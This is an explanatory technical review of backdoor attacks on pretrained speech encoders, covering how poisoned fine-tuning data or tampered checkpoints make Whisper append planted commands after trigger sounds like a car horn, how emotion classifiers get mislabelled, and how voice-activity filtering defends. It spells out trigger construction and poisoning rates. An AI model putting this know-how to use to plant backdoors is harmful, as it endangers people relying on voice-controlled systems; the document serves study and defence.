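# Backdoor vulnerability of pretrained speech encoders after fine-tuning

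## How speech encoders are reused and how a backdoor gets in

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), which other components use to identify the words, the speaker or the mood. Training a good one from scratch takes a lot of computing power and data. The largest training run in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used 128 graphics processors for about five days on 53,200 hours of recordings. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, the researchers then adapted the finished encoder into a transcriber that made about five errors per hundred words on clearly read English.

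Most developers download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights, and fine-tune it by training it further on data for their own task. Most research on the risks of this practice uses four encoders: wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from Facebook AI, WavLM from Microsoft, and the encoder inside OpenAI's transcription model Whisper.

A developer who works this way relies on weights that someone else trained and often on recordings that someone else labelled. An attacker who tampers with either may be able to plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen or degraded output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a sound, such as a dog bark or a typewriter click, or a property of a voice. The usual test on held-out data misses the backdoor because ordinary recordings do not contain the trigger.

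### From sound to frame vectors

Digital audio is a list of air-pressure readings, 16,000 per second for all four encoders. In wav2vec 2.0, seven convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters along the signal) condense these readings into one vector roughly every 20 milliseconds. Each vector is computed from a 25-millisecond slice of sound, called a frame. One second of speech gives about 49 vectors, and a click lasting a fifth of a second affects about ten of them.

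The vectors then pass through a Transformer, a network whose layers let each frame's vector draw on every other frame's. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 of these layers and the large version has 24. The output is still one vector per frame, but each vector now depends on the whole recording. This helps because the same sound can belong to different words in different sentences. It also means that a short click can, in principle, change the vectors of frames far from it.

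HuBERT and WavLM keep this layout with small changes. Whisper starts from a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, computed every 10 milliseconds. A convolutional layer then halves the rate, so Whisper's encoder also produces a vector every 20 milliseconds, or 1,500 for each 30-second segment.

### What the encoders learn before anyone reuses them

Baevski and colleagues pretrained wav2vec 2.0 on a kind of multiple-choice test. They hid about 49 percent of the frame vectors, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds, and put a shared placeholder in their place. A separate module turned the original frames into discrete units, each a combination of entries from two codebooks of 320 entries. For every hidden frame $t$, the Transformer's output $c_t$ has to match the true unit $q_t$ better than it matches 100 distractors, which are units from other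 hidden frames of the same recording:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $Q_t$ contains the true unit and the distractors, and $\kappa$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. A second term encourages even use of the codebook entries. Since the distractors come from the same recording, the speaker's identity and the hum of the room should help little in identifying the true unit, so the model has to rely mostly on the surrounding speech.

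For HuBERT, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, replaced the contest between candidates with a labelling task. They ran k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into clusters, over simple acoustic measurements, and so gave every frame one of 100 cluster numbers. The network then predicts the numbers of the hidden frames. With $M$ for the set of hidden frames, $\tilde{X}$ for the partly hidden recording and $z_t$ for the cluster number of frame $t$, the loss is

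$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

Unmasked frames add nothing to this sum, so training does not reward the network for imitating the clustering algorithm on sounds it can already hear. After the first round, Hsu and colleagues clustered again, into 500 groups, using the first network's internal vectors, and trained on the new labels. They argue that the crudeness of the clusters matters less than one would think, because the method relies more on consistent labels than on correct ones.

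*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) mixed background noise or a second speaker into some of the training recordings, over less than half of each recording's length, and trained the network to predict the cluster labels of the original speech. To do this, the network has to follow the main speaker through the mixture. The paper also expanded the training audio beyond audiobooks to include podcasts, YouTube and European Parliament recordings, 94,000 hours in all. This pretraining doesn't guarantee that the encoder will ignore a stray click after fine-tuning. It taught the encoder that extra sounds are irrelevant to the cluster labels, but fine-tuning on poisoned data supplies new labels for which one particular sound is highly relevant.

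These three encoders learn from audio alone. Whisper learned from transcripts, 680,000 hours of audio paired with text from the internet, according to Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Its encoder feeds a decoder, a second Transformer that writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) splits the probability of a whole transcript, given the audio $a$, into one factor per token:

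$$P(w_1, \dots, w_N \mid a) = P(w_1 \mid a) \cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1, a) \cdots P(w_N \mid w_1, \dots, w_{N-1}, a)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the tokens in the order the decoder writes them. Each token depends on the sound and the text so far.

Whisper can transcribe speech as soon as it is downloaded, and people fine-tune it mainly for special vocabulary or conditions. The other three have no decoder that turns their vectors into usable output, so anyone who wants a transcript or an emotion label from them must supply labelled data. Radford and colleagues criticize this requirement on grounds of convenience and robustness, but it also gives attackers an opening.

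### Three ways to reuse an encoder

The method that takes the least compute keeps the encoder frozen, so its weights do not change, and trains only a small network on top, usually called a head. The head can read the encoder's last layer or a weighted sum of all its layers. Chen and colleagues explain that the sum is useful because upper layers help most with transcription, while lower layers are more effective for checking who is speaking.

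In partial fine-tuning, the developer freezes some of the encoder and trains the rest along with the head. For example, in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) froze the bottom 9 of WavLM's 24 Transformer layers and trained the top 15.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Fortier and colleagues did this with Whisper's encoder because training only part of it proved unstable. By contrast, the standard recipe for wav2vec 2.0 trains only the new output layer for the first 10,000 updates, then trains the Transformer as well, but never updates the convolutional layers. HuBERT's recipe also keeps the convolutional layers frozen. Developers who follow either recipe often say they fine-tuned the whole model, even though these layers, which process the audio first, are unchanged from the download.

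### Poisoned data and poisoned checkpoints

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoored network as one that performs as well as a clean network on the user's own test data but behaves differently on inputs with a secret property chosen by the attacker. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the output, for example by making the network label every clip with a click as "angry". An untargeted attack only makes the output worse.

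An attacker can insert a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data, without changing the pretrained checkpoint. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) describes a hypothetical robotics team that wants Whisper to understand the names of its machines and work areas. The team downloads a dataset of spoken instructions published by an attacker, who made it good enough to attract users but added trigger sounds paired with false transcripts. The fine-tuned model handles ordinary commands well, but it transcribes the trigger sound as a command that nobody spoke, and a vehicle acts on it.

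This attacker needs no access to the model. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, assume an attacker who controls a small number of training examples and knows nothing about the network's architecture or how it is trained. They consider this realistic because speech datasets are often crowdsourced, so a malicious contributor can upload recordings.

The other route is to poison the checkpoint and let the victim fine-tune it on clean data. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) describe an attacker who downloads a public encoder, trains a backdoor into it and publishes the altered version. A developer fine-tunes this version and builds it into a product such as a voice-controlled lock. The attacker then plays the trigger near the microphone. Because the attacker cannot know whether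 the encoder will be used to transcribe speech or verify speakers, they cannot choose a target label. Yun and colleagues therefore study untargeted attacks.

People were downloading speech models on trust well before these encoders existed. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) reported more than 16,000 downloads of Mozilla's DeepSpeech model within two months and noted that there was no way to validate a model someone else had trained.

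If the training data is poisoned, the tampered recordings are on the developer's own disk, where someone could listen to them. If the checkpoint is poisoned instead, all the developer's recordings are clean, and the evidence is somewhere in the model's weights, of which the large HuBERT has 317 million. Each training pass over poisoned data reinforces the backdoor, while a pass over clean data may weaken it, or may leave it unchanged if nothing in the data resembles the trigger.

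The risk from each route therefore depends on how the encoder is reused, and no single method is safe against both. A frozen encoder cannot learn anything from poisoned data, but the head still can if the click changes the vectors it receives. If the encoder was already poisoned, freezing it leaves the backdoored weights unchanged.

A developer who fine-tunes on poisoned data and then shares the resulting model has published a poisoned checkpoint, possibly without ever finding out. Fortier and colleagues test such a case in a speech language model, which joins a speech encoder to a text language model through a small connecting network.

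### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{altered training examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

Fortier and colleagues alter examples in place, while Gu and colleagues keep the originals and add doctored copies. The choice slightly changes the doctored share of the dataset. Altering 50 clips in a set of 1,000 makes that share 5 percent, while adding 50 doctored copies makes it 4.8 percent.

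For a targeted attack, the main result is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that give the target output}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

Clean accuracy is the model's performance without the trigger, and it only means something next to the performance of a model trained on clean data. For transcription the usual measure is word error rate,

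$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "bring the ball here" and the model writes "bring ball over here", there is one deletion and one insertion against four words, so the rate is 50 percent. It can exceed 100 percent. A backdoor that appends six words to a perfect four-word transcript gives 150. Radford and colleagues warn that the measure also punishes harmless differences of formatting. On several datasets, standardising the text before scoring cut it by up to half, so two word error rates are comparable only if the researchers prepared the text in the same way.

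In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 training clips, labelled with six emotions in roughly equal numbers. An attacker adds a click to 50 clips that are not angry and relabels them "angry", which is a poisoning rate of 5 percent. The developer fine-tunes an encoder on this set. For comparison, someone fine-tunes a second copy of the encoder on the untouched clips. Both models then classify 600 new clips, 100 per emotion, with and without the click.

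| Measure | Model trained on clean clips | Model trained on poisoned clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the click, 600 clips | 378 (63%) | 372 (62%) |
| "Angry" for the 500 other clips, without the click | 55 (11%) | 65 (13%) |
| "Angry" for the 500 other clips, with the click | 60 (12%) | 450 (90%) |

The developer would find the top row reassuring, since two training runs can easily differ by one point. The bottom row shows the attack success rate, which is 90 percent. The middle row helps estimate the false-positive rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the backdoor fires anyway. A single wrong answer could come from the backdoor or from an ordinary mistake, but the excess over the clean model is about two points.

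The 90 percent should be compared with the 12 percent from the clean model. That model has no backdoor, but it labels 60 of the 500 clicked clips "angry" because emotion recognition is hard and some sad or fearful voices sound angry. A model that guessed at random among six balanced classes would do so 17 percent of the time. An attack success rate of 20 percent may therefore not indicate a backdoor in this task, though it would be alarming in a task with a hundred classes.

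The choice of test clips also affects this floor. The example excludes clips that are truly angry, whereas *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) computes attack success on the entire test set. Under that method, a flawless clean model in the example would score 17 percent by labelling the angry clips correctly. With two classes, such as male and female voices, the floor is about half. In transcription, it is close to zero when the output must match the attacker's sentence exactly, as Fortier and colleagues require.

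Xin and colleagues' results include a floor of this kind. One of their triggers was a 21-kilohertz tone, but the audio in one dataset had only 16,000 readings per second, too few to represent any frequency above 8 kilohertz. The tone was essentially lost, yet the attack success rate was still 14.6 percent for one network and 2.5 percent for another, on a task with ten classes.

An untargeted attack needs a different comparison, which is how much the trigger lowers the accuracy of a model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs, freezing its convolutional layers and retraining the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9 percent of ordinary signs correctly, and 61.6 percent when the trigger was present. In a network built the same way from a model without a backdoor, accuracy fell from 72.7 to 70.2 percent.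 The trigger therefore lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points even without a backdoor, and most of the 13-point fall comes from the backdoor. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can outlast clean retraining when the feature-extracting layers stay frozen, but it gives much less reason to expect the same under full fine-tuning.

### From street signs to spoken keywords

Research on backdoors began with images. Gu and colleagues made a handwritten-digit classifier change its answer when a single pixel in the corner was bright, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

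Backdoor attacks carried over easily to audio. According to Koffas and colleagues, Liu and colleagues added background noise to recordings and retrained a model to recognise the result as a chosen word. Koffas and colleagues then made the trigger inaudible by using a 21-kilohertz tone, the same kind that Xin and colleagues later tried. Koffas and colleagues attacked keyword spotters, small networks that sort one-second clips into a list of 10 or 30 words, and achieved a success rate of up to 100 percent by altering less than 1 percent of the training clips. They had to convert the audio to 44,100 readings per second to represent the tone. The four pretrained encoders take audio at 16,000 readings per second, so a pure tone of that pitch would not survive in their input.

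Everyday sounds avoid this problem. Xin and colleagues used rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers. On spoken keywords, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned, attack success rates were between 96 and nearly 100 percent, and clean accuracy stayed within about two points of the clean model's. Natural rain can set off such a backdoor without an attacker nearby. They also achieved a success rate above 90 percent on one network without changing any labels, so a reviewer who looks only for mislabelled clips would have missed the attack.

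*Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (Yan, Lan and Yan, 2023) surveys attacks on speech recognition and on speaker recognition, the task of identifying who is talking. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) separates attacks that embed a signal in the recording from later ones that rely on properties of the speech itself, such as its pitch. A filter that removes everything except speech may remove an embedded signal such as a bird call, but it will not remove a trigger that is part of the voice.

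Bartolini and colleagues point out a limitation of nearly all the early audio experiments, which attacked keyword spotters and other small word classifiers. The networks of Koffas and colleagues had between about 180,000 and 6 million trainable weights, so the large HuBERT is some fifty times the size of the biggest. These small networks also learned the words and the trigger together. A pretrained encoder is exposed to the trigger only after training on tens of thousands of hours of ordinary speech, and often in a brief round of fine-tuning that updates only some of its layers. It isn't obvious whether these differences make a backdoor easier or harder to plant. Koffas and colleagues found their larger convolutional network easier to backdoor than the smaller one, and attributed this to its greater capacity to learn from a few examples. Yet their recurrent network, which reads the sound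 in sequence, was harder to backdoor than either, so size was not the only factor even among small models. An attacker also has more to gain from a model like Whisper, which can write out a complete instruction, than from a keyword spotter, which can only return a word from its list.

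## Whisper fine-tuned on poisoned robot commands

In 2024, Bartolini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could plant a complete instruction of this kind in Whisper. This was an early poisoning experiment on a sequence-to-sequence speech model, which turns audio into text of any length instead of choosing a word from a list. The experiment used the smallest version of Whisper, and later attacks have reached larger ones. It is still the simplest case to understand, because the attacker changes only the fine-tuning data and the backdoor only adds words to a transcript.

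In *The last Dance*, Mengara (2024) had already tried to trick audio transformers seven months earlier. According to Bartolini and colleagues, Mengara poisoned several speech recognition models, including Whisper, with a method that uses diffusion sampling (generating data by removing noise step by step). Until then, attacks had usually targeted keyword spotters, where an attacker who wanted the output "move forward and stop" would have to poison "forward" and "stop" separately. With a model that writes whole sentences, the attacker can plant the full phrase at once.

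### A useful dataset with a few bad clips

Seven people each recorded the same 100 phrases to create the command dataset that the hypothetical robotics team downloads. The phrases range from "stop" to an 18-word order naming a truck, a ball and a robot arm. The researchers used 560 of the 700 recordings for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing.

They then improved the training set, as the attacker in the scenario would. They made two noisy copies of every training recording, one with industrial background noise and one with the noise of an engineering lab, and added clips of pure background noise with an empty transcript. The final set had 1,700 clips. The recordings and their copies account for 1,680, which leaves about 20 clips of pure noise.

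The victim's model was Whisper Tiny, which has 39 million weights, compared with well over a billion in the largest Whisper. Bartolini and colleagues chose Tiny because the bigger versions need more powerful hardware to fine-tune, and a small robotics team might well make the same choice.

The triggers were sounds that would not seem out of place in an industrial building: a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm sounding either two or three times. Each trigger had 8 to 12 samples, so the model could learn a kind of sound rather than one exact recording. However, the paper doesn't report holding out any of these samples for testing, so some of the measured success may come from sounds that were already in the training data.

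The five target phrases were "reboot", "shut down", "turn left", "Hey RV, stop" and "move forward and stop" (RV stands for robotic vehicle). Only "Hey RV, stop" was among the 100 recorded phrases. The other four use words from the recordings in new combinations, so the attack can also target commands that are not in the dataset.

The poisoning rates were 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent, or 8, 17, 34 and 85 of the 1,700 clips. Each run planted one trigger with one phrase. Five triggers, five phrases and four rates make 100 combinations, and the researchers fine-tuned Whisper five times on each to even out chance differences, for 500 runs. Doctoring 85 clips is not much work, but it's unclear whether the number of clips or their share of the dataset matters more, because the dataset was always the same size. In a set of 100,000 clips, 85 would be less than 0.1 percent, well below the lowest rate tested.

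### How a horn turns into words

To doctor a clip, the researchers joined the trigger to the start or the end of the speech and joined the target phrase to the transcript. They left everything else as it was. If someone says "bring the ball here" and a horn follows, the transcript reads "bring the ball here shut down". (The paper's text and diagram put the phrase at the same end as the sound. Its pseudocode puts them at opposite ends, which is probably a slip.)

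The effect of such a clip on training is easiest to see in the loss. Write $a$ for the speech, $\tau$ for the trigger after it, $T$ for the true transcript and $T_\tau$ for the added phrase. Because the decoder writes one token at a time, the loss for the whole transcript splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(T, T_\tau \mid a, \tau) = \underbrace{-\log P(T \mid a, \tau)}_{\text{the real command}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log P(T_\tau \mid T, a, \tau)}_{\text{the added phrase}}$$

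The first part trains the model to transcribe the real command correctly, as a clean clip with some noise at the end would. The second part trains it to write the phrase after the command. These goals don't conflict. The decoder normally ends the transcript after the last spoken word, so the backdoor mainly has to make it continue. After that, the preceding text makes the phrase easier to produce, since "stop" is already a likely next word after "move forward and".

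So the model learns to transcribe a sound as words, much as it would learn an unfamiliar name, and does not have to ignore what the speaker said. Replacing the speaker's words is harder. Fortier and colleagues wanted one fixed sentence to replace the entire transcript, and had to repeat their trigger throughout the recording before the attack worked. Bartolini and colleagues mention replacement as a possible next step but did not try it.

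The results for triggers played alone support this reading. Nearly all the doctored clips contained speech, yet four of the five triggers also produced their phrase without speech. The model had evidently associated the phrase with the sound itself rather than with the sound and a command together.

Whisper also tends to write words when nobody is speaking, which probably makes the attacker's job easier. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran an unmodified large-v3 model on 301,317 recordings without speech and got words for 40.3 percent of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching", which the researchers attribute to video transcripts in Whisper's training data. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani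 and Jadliwala, 2026) gives the example of a car horn transcribed as "the train is coming up".

Without poisoning, these outputs are unstable. When Barański and colleagues shortened or extended the same sounds, fewer than a third of the invented transcripts matched the text Whisper had written for the original sound. The decoder already has a loose tendency to write something, and fine-tuning on doctored clips trains it to write a fixed phrase for a particular sound. This could plausibly explain why so few clips are enough, but none of these studies tested it directly, and both groups measured the tendency in versions of Whisper larger than Tiny.

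Bartolini and colleagues also treat Whisper as a single unit. They don't examine whether the encoder learned to mark the trigger in its vectors or the decoder learned to respond to a difference that was already there. The answer determines whether someone who reuses only the encoder also gets the backdoor.

### Attack success and ordinary accuracy

The researchers tested each backdoored model in five conditions: with the trigger after speech, before speech, on its own, within industrial noise, and within unintelligible background talk. At 5 percent poisoning, all five triggers reached an average attack success rate of about 90 percent when they came directly before or after speech. A car horn after speech succeeded about 90 percent of the time with only 2 percent poisoning, or 34 doctored clips, in the runs that the researchers later used to test a defence.

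The paper gives no matching figure for a model fine-tuned on clean data. That figure should be near zero because the targets are exact phrases, so the backdoor likely accounts for nearly all of the 90 percent.

Results varied more when the trigger was not next to clear speech. The sound of a hydraulic lift was the weakest trigger on its own, barely reaching 60 percent even with 85 doctored clips. Bartolini and colleagues suspect this is because it resembles the industrial noise in the noisy training clips, which the model had learned not to transcribe. This is a plausible guess, but they did not test it by training a model without those clips. If it is right, a developer who adds recordings of workplace noise with empty transcripts might weaken triggers that resemble the noise, even without knowing what they are. The noisy clips did little to stop a snap or a horn, which stand out from a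 steady hum.

Planting a four-word command was about as easy as planting a single word, and longer sounds were not reliably better triggers. Averaged over all poisoning rates, the car horn did slightly worse with "move forward and stop" than with "reboot", while the hydraulic lift did about 17.5 points better with the longer phrase in one comparison. The researchers note that the lift is the only steady sound of the five and that the others are short bursts or patterns of beeps, but five triggers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

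The poisoning barely affected ordinary transcription. The clean fine-tuned model had a word error rate of about 1 percent, and the poisoned models stayed within half a percentage point of that, with some doing slightly better. But the test set had only 70 clips. If the clips average ten words each, half a percentage point is three or four words, too few to distinguish a small harm from chance.

The low error rate is also weak evidence of how the model would perform for new users. The same seven people supplied the training and test recordings from the same list of 100 phrases, and the paper describes no attempt to separate speakers or phrases between the two sets. It also doesn't report how well the models transcribed the real command when a trigger was next to it. The loss suggests that they should still transcribe the command correctly, but a vehicle that received "shut down" with a garbled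 order would attract more attention than one that received it with a correct order.

The researchers ran the experiment digitally, joining sound files rather than playing a horn across a room into a microphone. Echo, distance and noise from other machines could make a trigger less reliable. Bartolini and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how sensitive a poisoned model would be in a physical setting. A warehouse has many horns, and they did not measure how often a different horn or a similar noise sets off the backdoor by accident. For a vehicle that moves among people, those accidents could matter as much as a deliberate attack.

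### Filtering out everything but speech

None of the five triggers is speech, so one obvious defence is to remove non-speech audio before it reaches Whisper. Voice activity detection (VAD) software does this, and a 2023 survey by Yan and colleagues had already suggested it against audio backdoors. Bartolini and colleagues tried Silero VAD, a small neural network that estimates whether a piece of audio contains speech.

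Their filter cuts a recording into chunks of 32 or 64 milliseconds and scores each one. It discards the chunks with low scores, joins the rest and passes the result to Whisper. The researchers also turned the volume down before scoring and restored it afterwards. In their first trials, lowering the volume reduced the scores of non-speech sounds, while speech scores stayed about the same.

They tested the filter on five backdoored models, one for each trigger, with 2 percent of the training clips poisoned.

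| Trigger | Length | Target phrase | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger snap | Well under 0.5 seconds | "Reboot" | Near zero |
| Car horn | 0.5 to 1 second | "Shut down" | Lower, but still about 60% when the horn follows speech (about 90% without the filter) |
| Reversing alarm, twice | About 1.5 seconds | "Turn left" | Lower, with more successes after speech or in background talk |
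| Reversing alarm, three times | About 2 seconds | "Hey RV, stop" | Lower, with more successes after speech or in background talk |
| Hydraulic lift | 2 to 3 seconds | "Move forward and stop" | Near zero |

Part of the horn probably gets through the filter because Silero's score for a chunk depends partly on the chunks before it. After a long spoken sentence, a short blast can still score as speech. Background talk causes a similar problem because the chunk does contain a voice. Neither situation is unusual in a workplace, where a horn can easily sound just after someone gives an order. The 60 percent figure is an average over several filter settings, so the strictest settings may do better.

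Stricter filtering also removes more speech. Word error rate rose from 1 percent without the filter to as much as 9.5 percent with it. The setting that Bartolini and colleagues recommend gives about 4 percent. In ten commands of ten words each, that means about four wrong words instead of one, and the worst setting would average nearly one wrong word per command. Speed was less of a problem, since filtering and transcription together still took much less time than the recording lasted.

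This drawback may come more from the particular filter than from the idea of filtering. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper that removes stretches without speech before it transcribes. On clearly read audiobooks, its word error rate was 2.7 percent, against 4.1 percent for the original large-v3 model. On recordings without speech, it produced text 5.2 percent of the time on average, while the original did so between 21 and 76 percent of the time on the three test sets. WhisperX discards whole regions, while Bartolini and colleagues score and discard pieces about as short as a single consonant, which probably makes it easier to damage a word.

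Barański and colleagues tested Silero under much harsher conditions. They took speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before it, after it or on both sides. Word error rate rose to 105 percent, mostly because Whisper invented and repeated text. Silero reduced it to 8 percent and cut the share of files with detectable invented text from 21 to 0.2 percent. WebRTC, an older detector, reduced the word error rate only to 68 percent, so the choice of detector matters a great deal. The remaining 8 percent with Silero must come from leftover noise or lost speech, which suggests that even a good filter makes some mistakes in a noisy place.

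These studies make it reasonable to try region-based filtering before accepting the fourfold rise in errors that Bartolini and colleagues report. However, neither study used a backdoored model, and a gentler filter might let more of a trigger through.

Checking the transcript afterwards looks less promising. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of phrases that Whisper often invents and deleted them from transcripts. That can work for "thanks for watching", but a robot's owner can't delete every "turn left", because some of those commands are real. They also describe a check that aligns the text with the audio and looks for speech sounds of implausible length. In principle this could expose a backdoor, since nobody can say "move forward and stop" in the time it takes to snap a finger. But they designed it for invented text and did not test it on planted phrases.

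Researchers disagree about how well voice activity detection can defend against backdoors. In *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the trigger was less than 0.04 seconds of padding at the end of the recording, either silence or a repeated piece of the recording. The attack fooled two speaker recognition networks more than 98 percent of the time, and neither Silero nor a second detector picked up the change. Bartolini and colleagues object that Ye and colleagues don't report how the detectors were set up, and their own results show that settings make a large difference. The objection is fair, especially since Ye and colleagues illustrate the failure with only two recordings. But better settings would not help much against the repeated version, because the copied audio is also speech. They also would not help much when the trigger is someone's normal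 voice, as in the attack on larger Whisper models in *You Are the Trigger*.

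## Four self-supervised encoders fine-tuned on poisoned emotion recordings

A trigger can also be a piece of speech. In June 2026, Huang, Xie and Zhang published an attack on emotion recognition, in which a model labels a recording with the speaker's mood. They added a short, quiet snippet of synthetic speech to some of the fine-tuning recordings and labelled them "angry", so that the fine-tuned model would label any recording containing the snippet "angry". One intended use of emotion recognition is in call centres, where such a backdoor could make calm calls look like disputes.

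Fortier and colleagues had attacked emotion recognition in 2025 as one of several tasks for a speech language model. Huang, Xie and Zhang studied it on its own, with four encoders and four datasets. The encoders are self-supervised, meaning they learned from audio without transcripts or labels. The researchers used the base versions of wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, data2vec (from the company behind wav2vec 2.0) and Microsoft's UniSpeech-SAT.

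### Two more ways to pretrain an encoder

The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders learned to identify discrete units of sound. Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, dropped the units and trained a network to predict its own internal vectors. There are two copies of the network. The "teacher" processes the whole recording, while the "student" processes a version with about half of the frames hidden. For each hidden frame $t$, the student has to predict the average output of the teacher's top eight layers. In the base version, which has 12 layers, the target is

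$$\text{target}(t) = \frac{v_5(t) + v_6(t) + \cdots + v_{12}(t)}{8}$$

Here $v_5(t)$ to $v_{12}(t)$ are the teacher's vectors for that frame at layers 5 to 12, rescaled so that no layer dominates. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the targets improve during training. The vectors come from a Transformer, so each frame's target depends on the whole recording.

In *UniSpeech-SAT*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) kept HuBERT's cluster prediction and added a task in which the network has to tell whether two vectors come from the same recording or different ones, which usually means different speakers. They also mixed fragments of other recordings into some of the training audio, as WavLM's developers did. With the encoder frozen, the base version of UniSpeech-SAT recognised emotions correctly 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for HuBERT and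 63.4 percent for wav2vec 2.0. The researchers suggest that emotion recognition, like speaker recognition, relies on information from the whole recording.

### Four small datasets

Emotion datasets are tiny compared with the audio used for pretraining. The three acted datasets below each contain 0.6 to 1.4 hours of speech, according to *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 32 emotion datasets.

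| Dataset | Language | Clips | Speakers | Emotions | Share already angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD | Arabic | 1,384 | Callers and hosts in eight videos | 3 | 54% |
| CaFE | Canadian French | 936 | 12 actors | 7 | 15% |
| CASIA | Mandarin | 1,200 | 4 actors | 6 | 17% |
| JL Corpus | New Zealand English | 2,400 | 4 actors | 5 main, 5 secondary | 20% with five labels, 10% with ten |

ANAD differs from the other datasets. Klaylat, Osman and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion recognition in Arabic speech*, built it from live calls to television talk shows. Eighteen people labelled each of the eight videos as happy, angry or surprised, and the researchers then cut the videos into one-second pieces, 741 of which are labelled "angry". Pieces of the same call can easily end up in both the training and the test data, so a model can infer the label from the voice or the phone line alone.

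The French recordings are much more controlled. In *A Canadian French Emotional Speech Dataset* (2018), 12 actors speak the same six sentences in six emotions, each at two intensities, and once in a neutral voice. Of the 936 clips, 144 are angry.

### Attack success at a 60 percent poisoning rate

Huang, Xie and Zhang chose a poisoning rate of 60 percent as representative and reported these attack success rates:

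| Dataset | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| CaFE | 74.1% | 87.9% | 75.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| CASIA | 45.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 37.5% | 47.2% |
| JL Corpus | 88.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 66.0% | 78.7% |
| Average | 77.0% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 63.4% | |

The averages in the last column are calculated from the figures in the table. The paper's text gives higher averages (96.3, 80.0, 53.1 and 82.8 percent) without explaining the difference. The text's averages for the encoders do match the table.

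UniSpeech-SAT, wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec are practically tied, and each has the highest success rate on at least one dataset. The tests also seem to have been small. All four CaFE figures match whole numbers of clips out of 58, and all four CASIA figures match whole numbers out of 72. If those are the test sizes, the 12-point gap between UniSpeech-SAT and wav2vec 2.0 on CaFE is a difference of seven clips.

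WavLM's result is harder to attribute to chance. It came last on every dataset, 8 to 12 points behind the next lowest encoder. If all four encoders were equally vulnerable, the same one would come last on four independent datasets about one time in 64.

WavLM's pretraining is one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues trained it to follow the main speaker through added noise and other voices, and a quiet snippet of synthetic speech is much like a faint second speaker. But UniSpeech-SAT also learned from mixed voices, and it has the highest average of the four. WavLM's training on noise might account for the difference, though nobody has tested this by pretraining the same encoder with and without the noise.

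Huang, Xie and Zhang also conclude that self-supervised encoders are particularly susceptible to such triggers. Their comparison can't support this, because all four encoders are self-supervised. It does show that an attacker could poison a dataset without knowing which of the four a developer will use.

### Clips that were already angry

Huang, Xie and Zhang, like Koffas and colleagues, computed attack success on all triggered clips, including those already labelled angry. On ANAD, a model that had no backdoor and classified every clip correctly would therefore score about 54 percent.

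A rough correction is possible. Let $s$ be the reported success rate and $a$ the share of test clips that were already angry. Even if the model labels all of those "angry", its success rate on the other clips must be at least

$$\frac{s - a}{1 - a}$$

For WavLM on ANAD, this gives $(88.0 - 53.5)/(100 - 53.5)$, or 74 percent. The table below assumes that the test clips have the same mix of emotions as the full datasets, and that the JL Corpus has five equally common labels.

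| Dataset | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD | 100% | 94% | 97% | 74% |
| CaFE | 69% | 86% | 72% | 55% |
| CASIA | 35% | 40% | 47% | 25% |
| JL Corpus | 85% | 72% | 78% | 58% |

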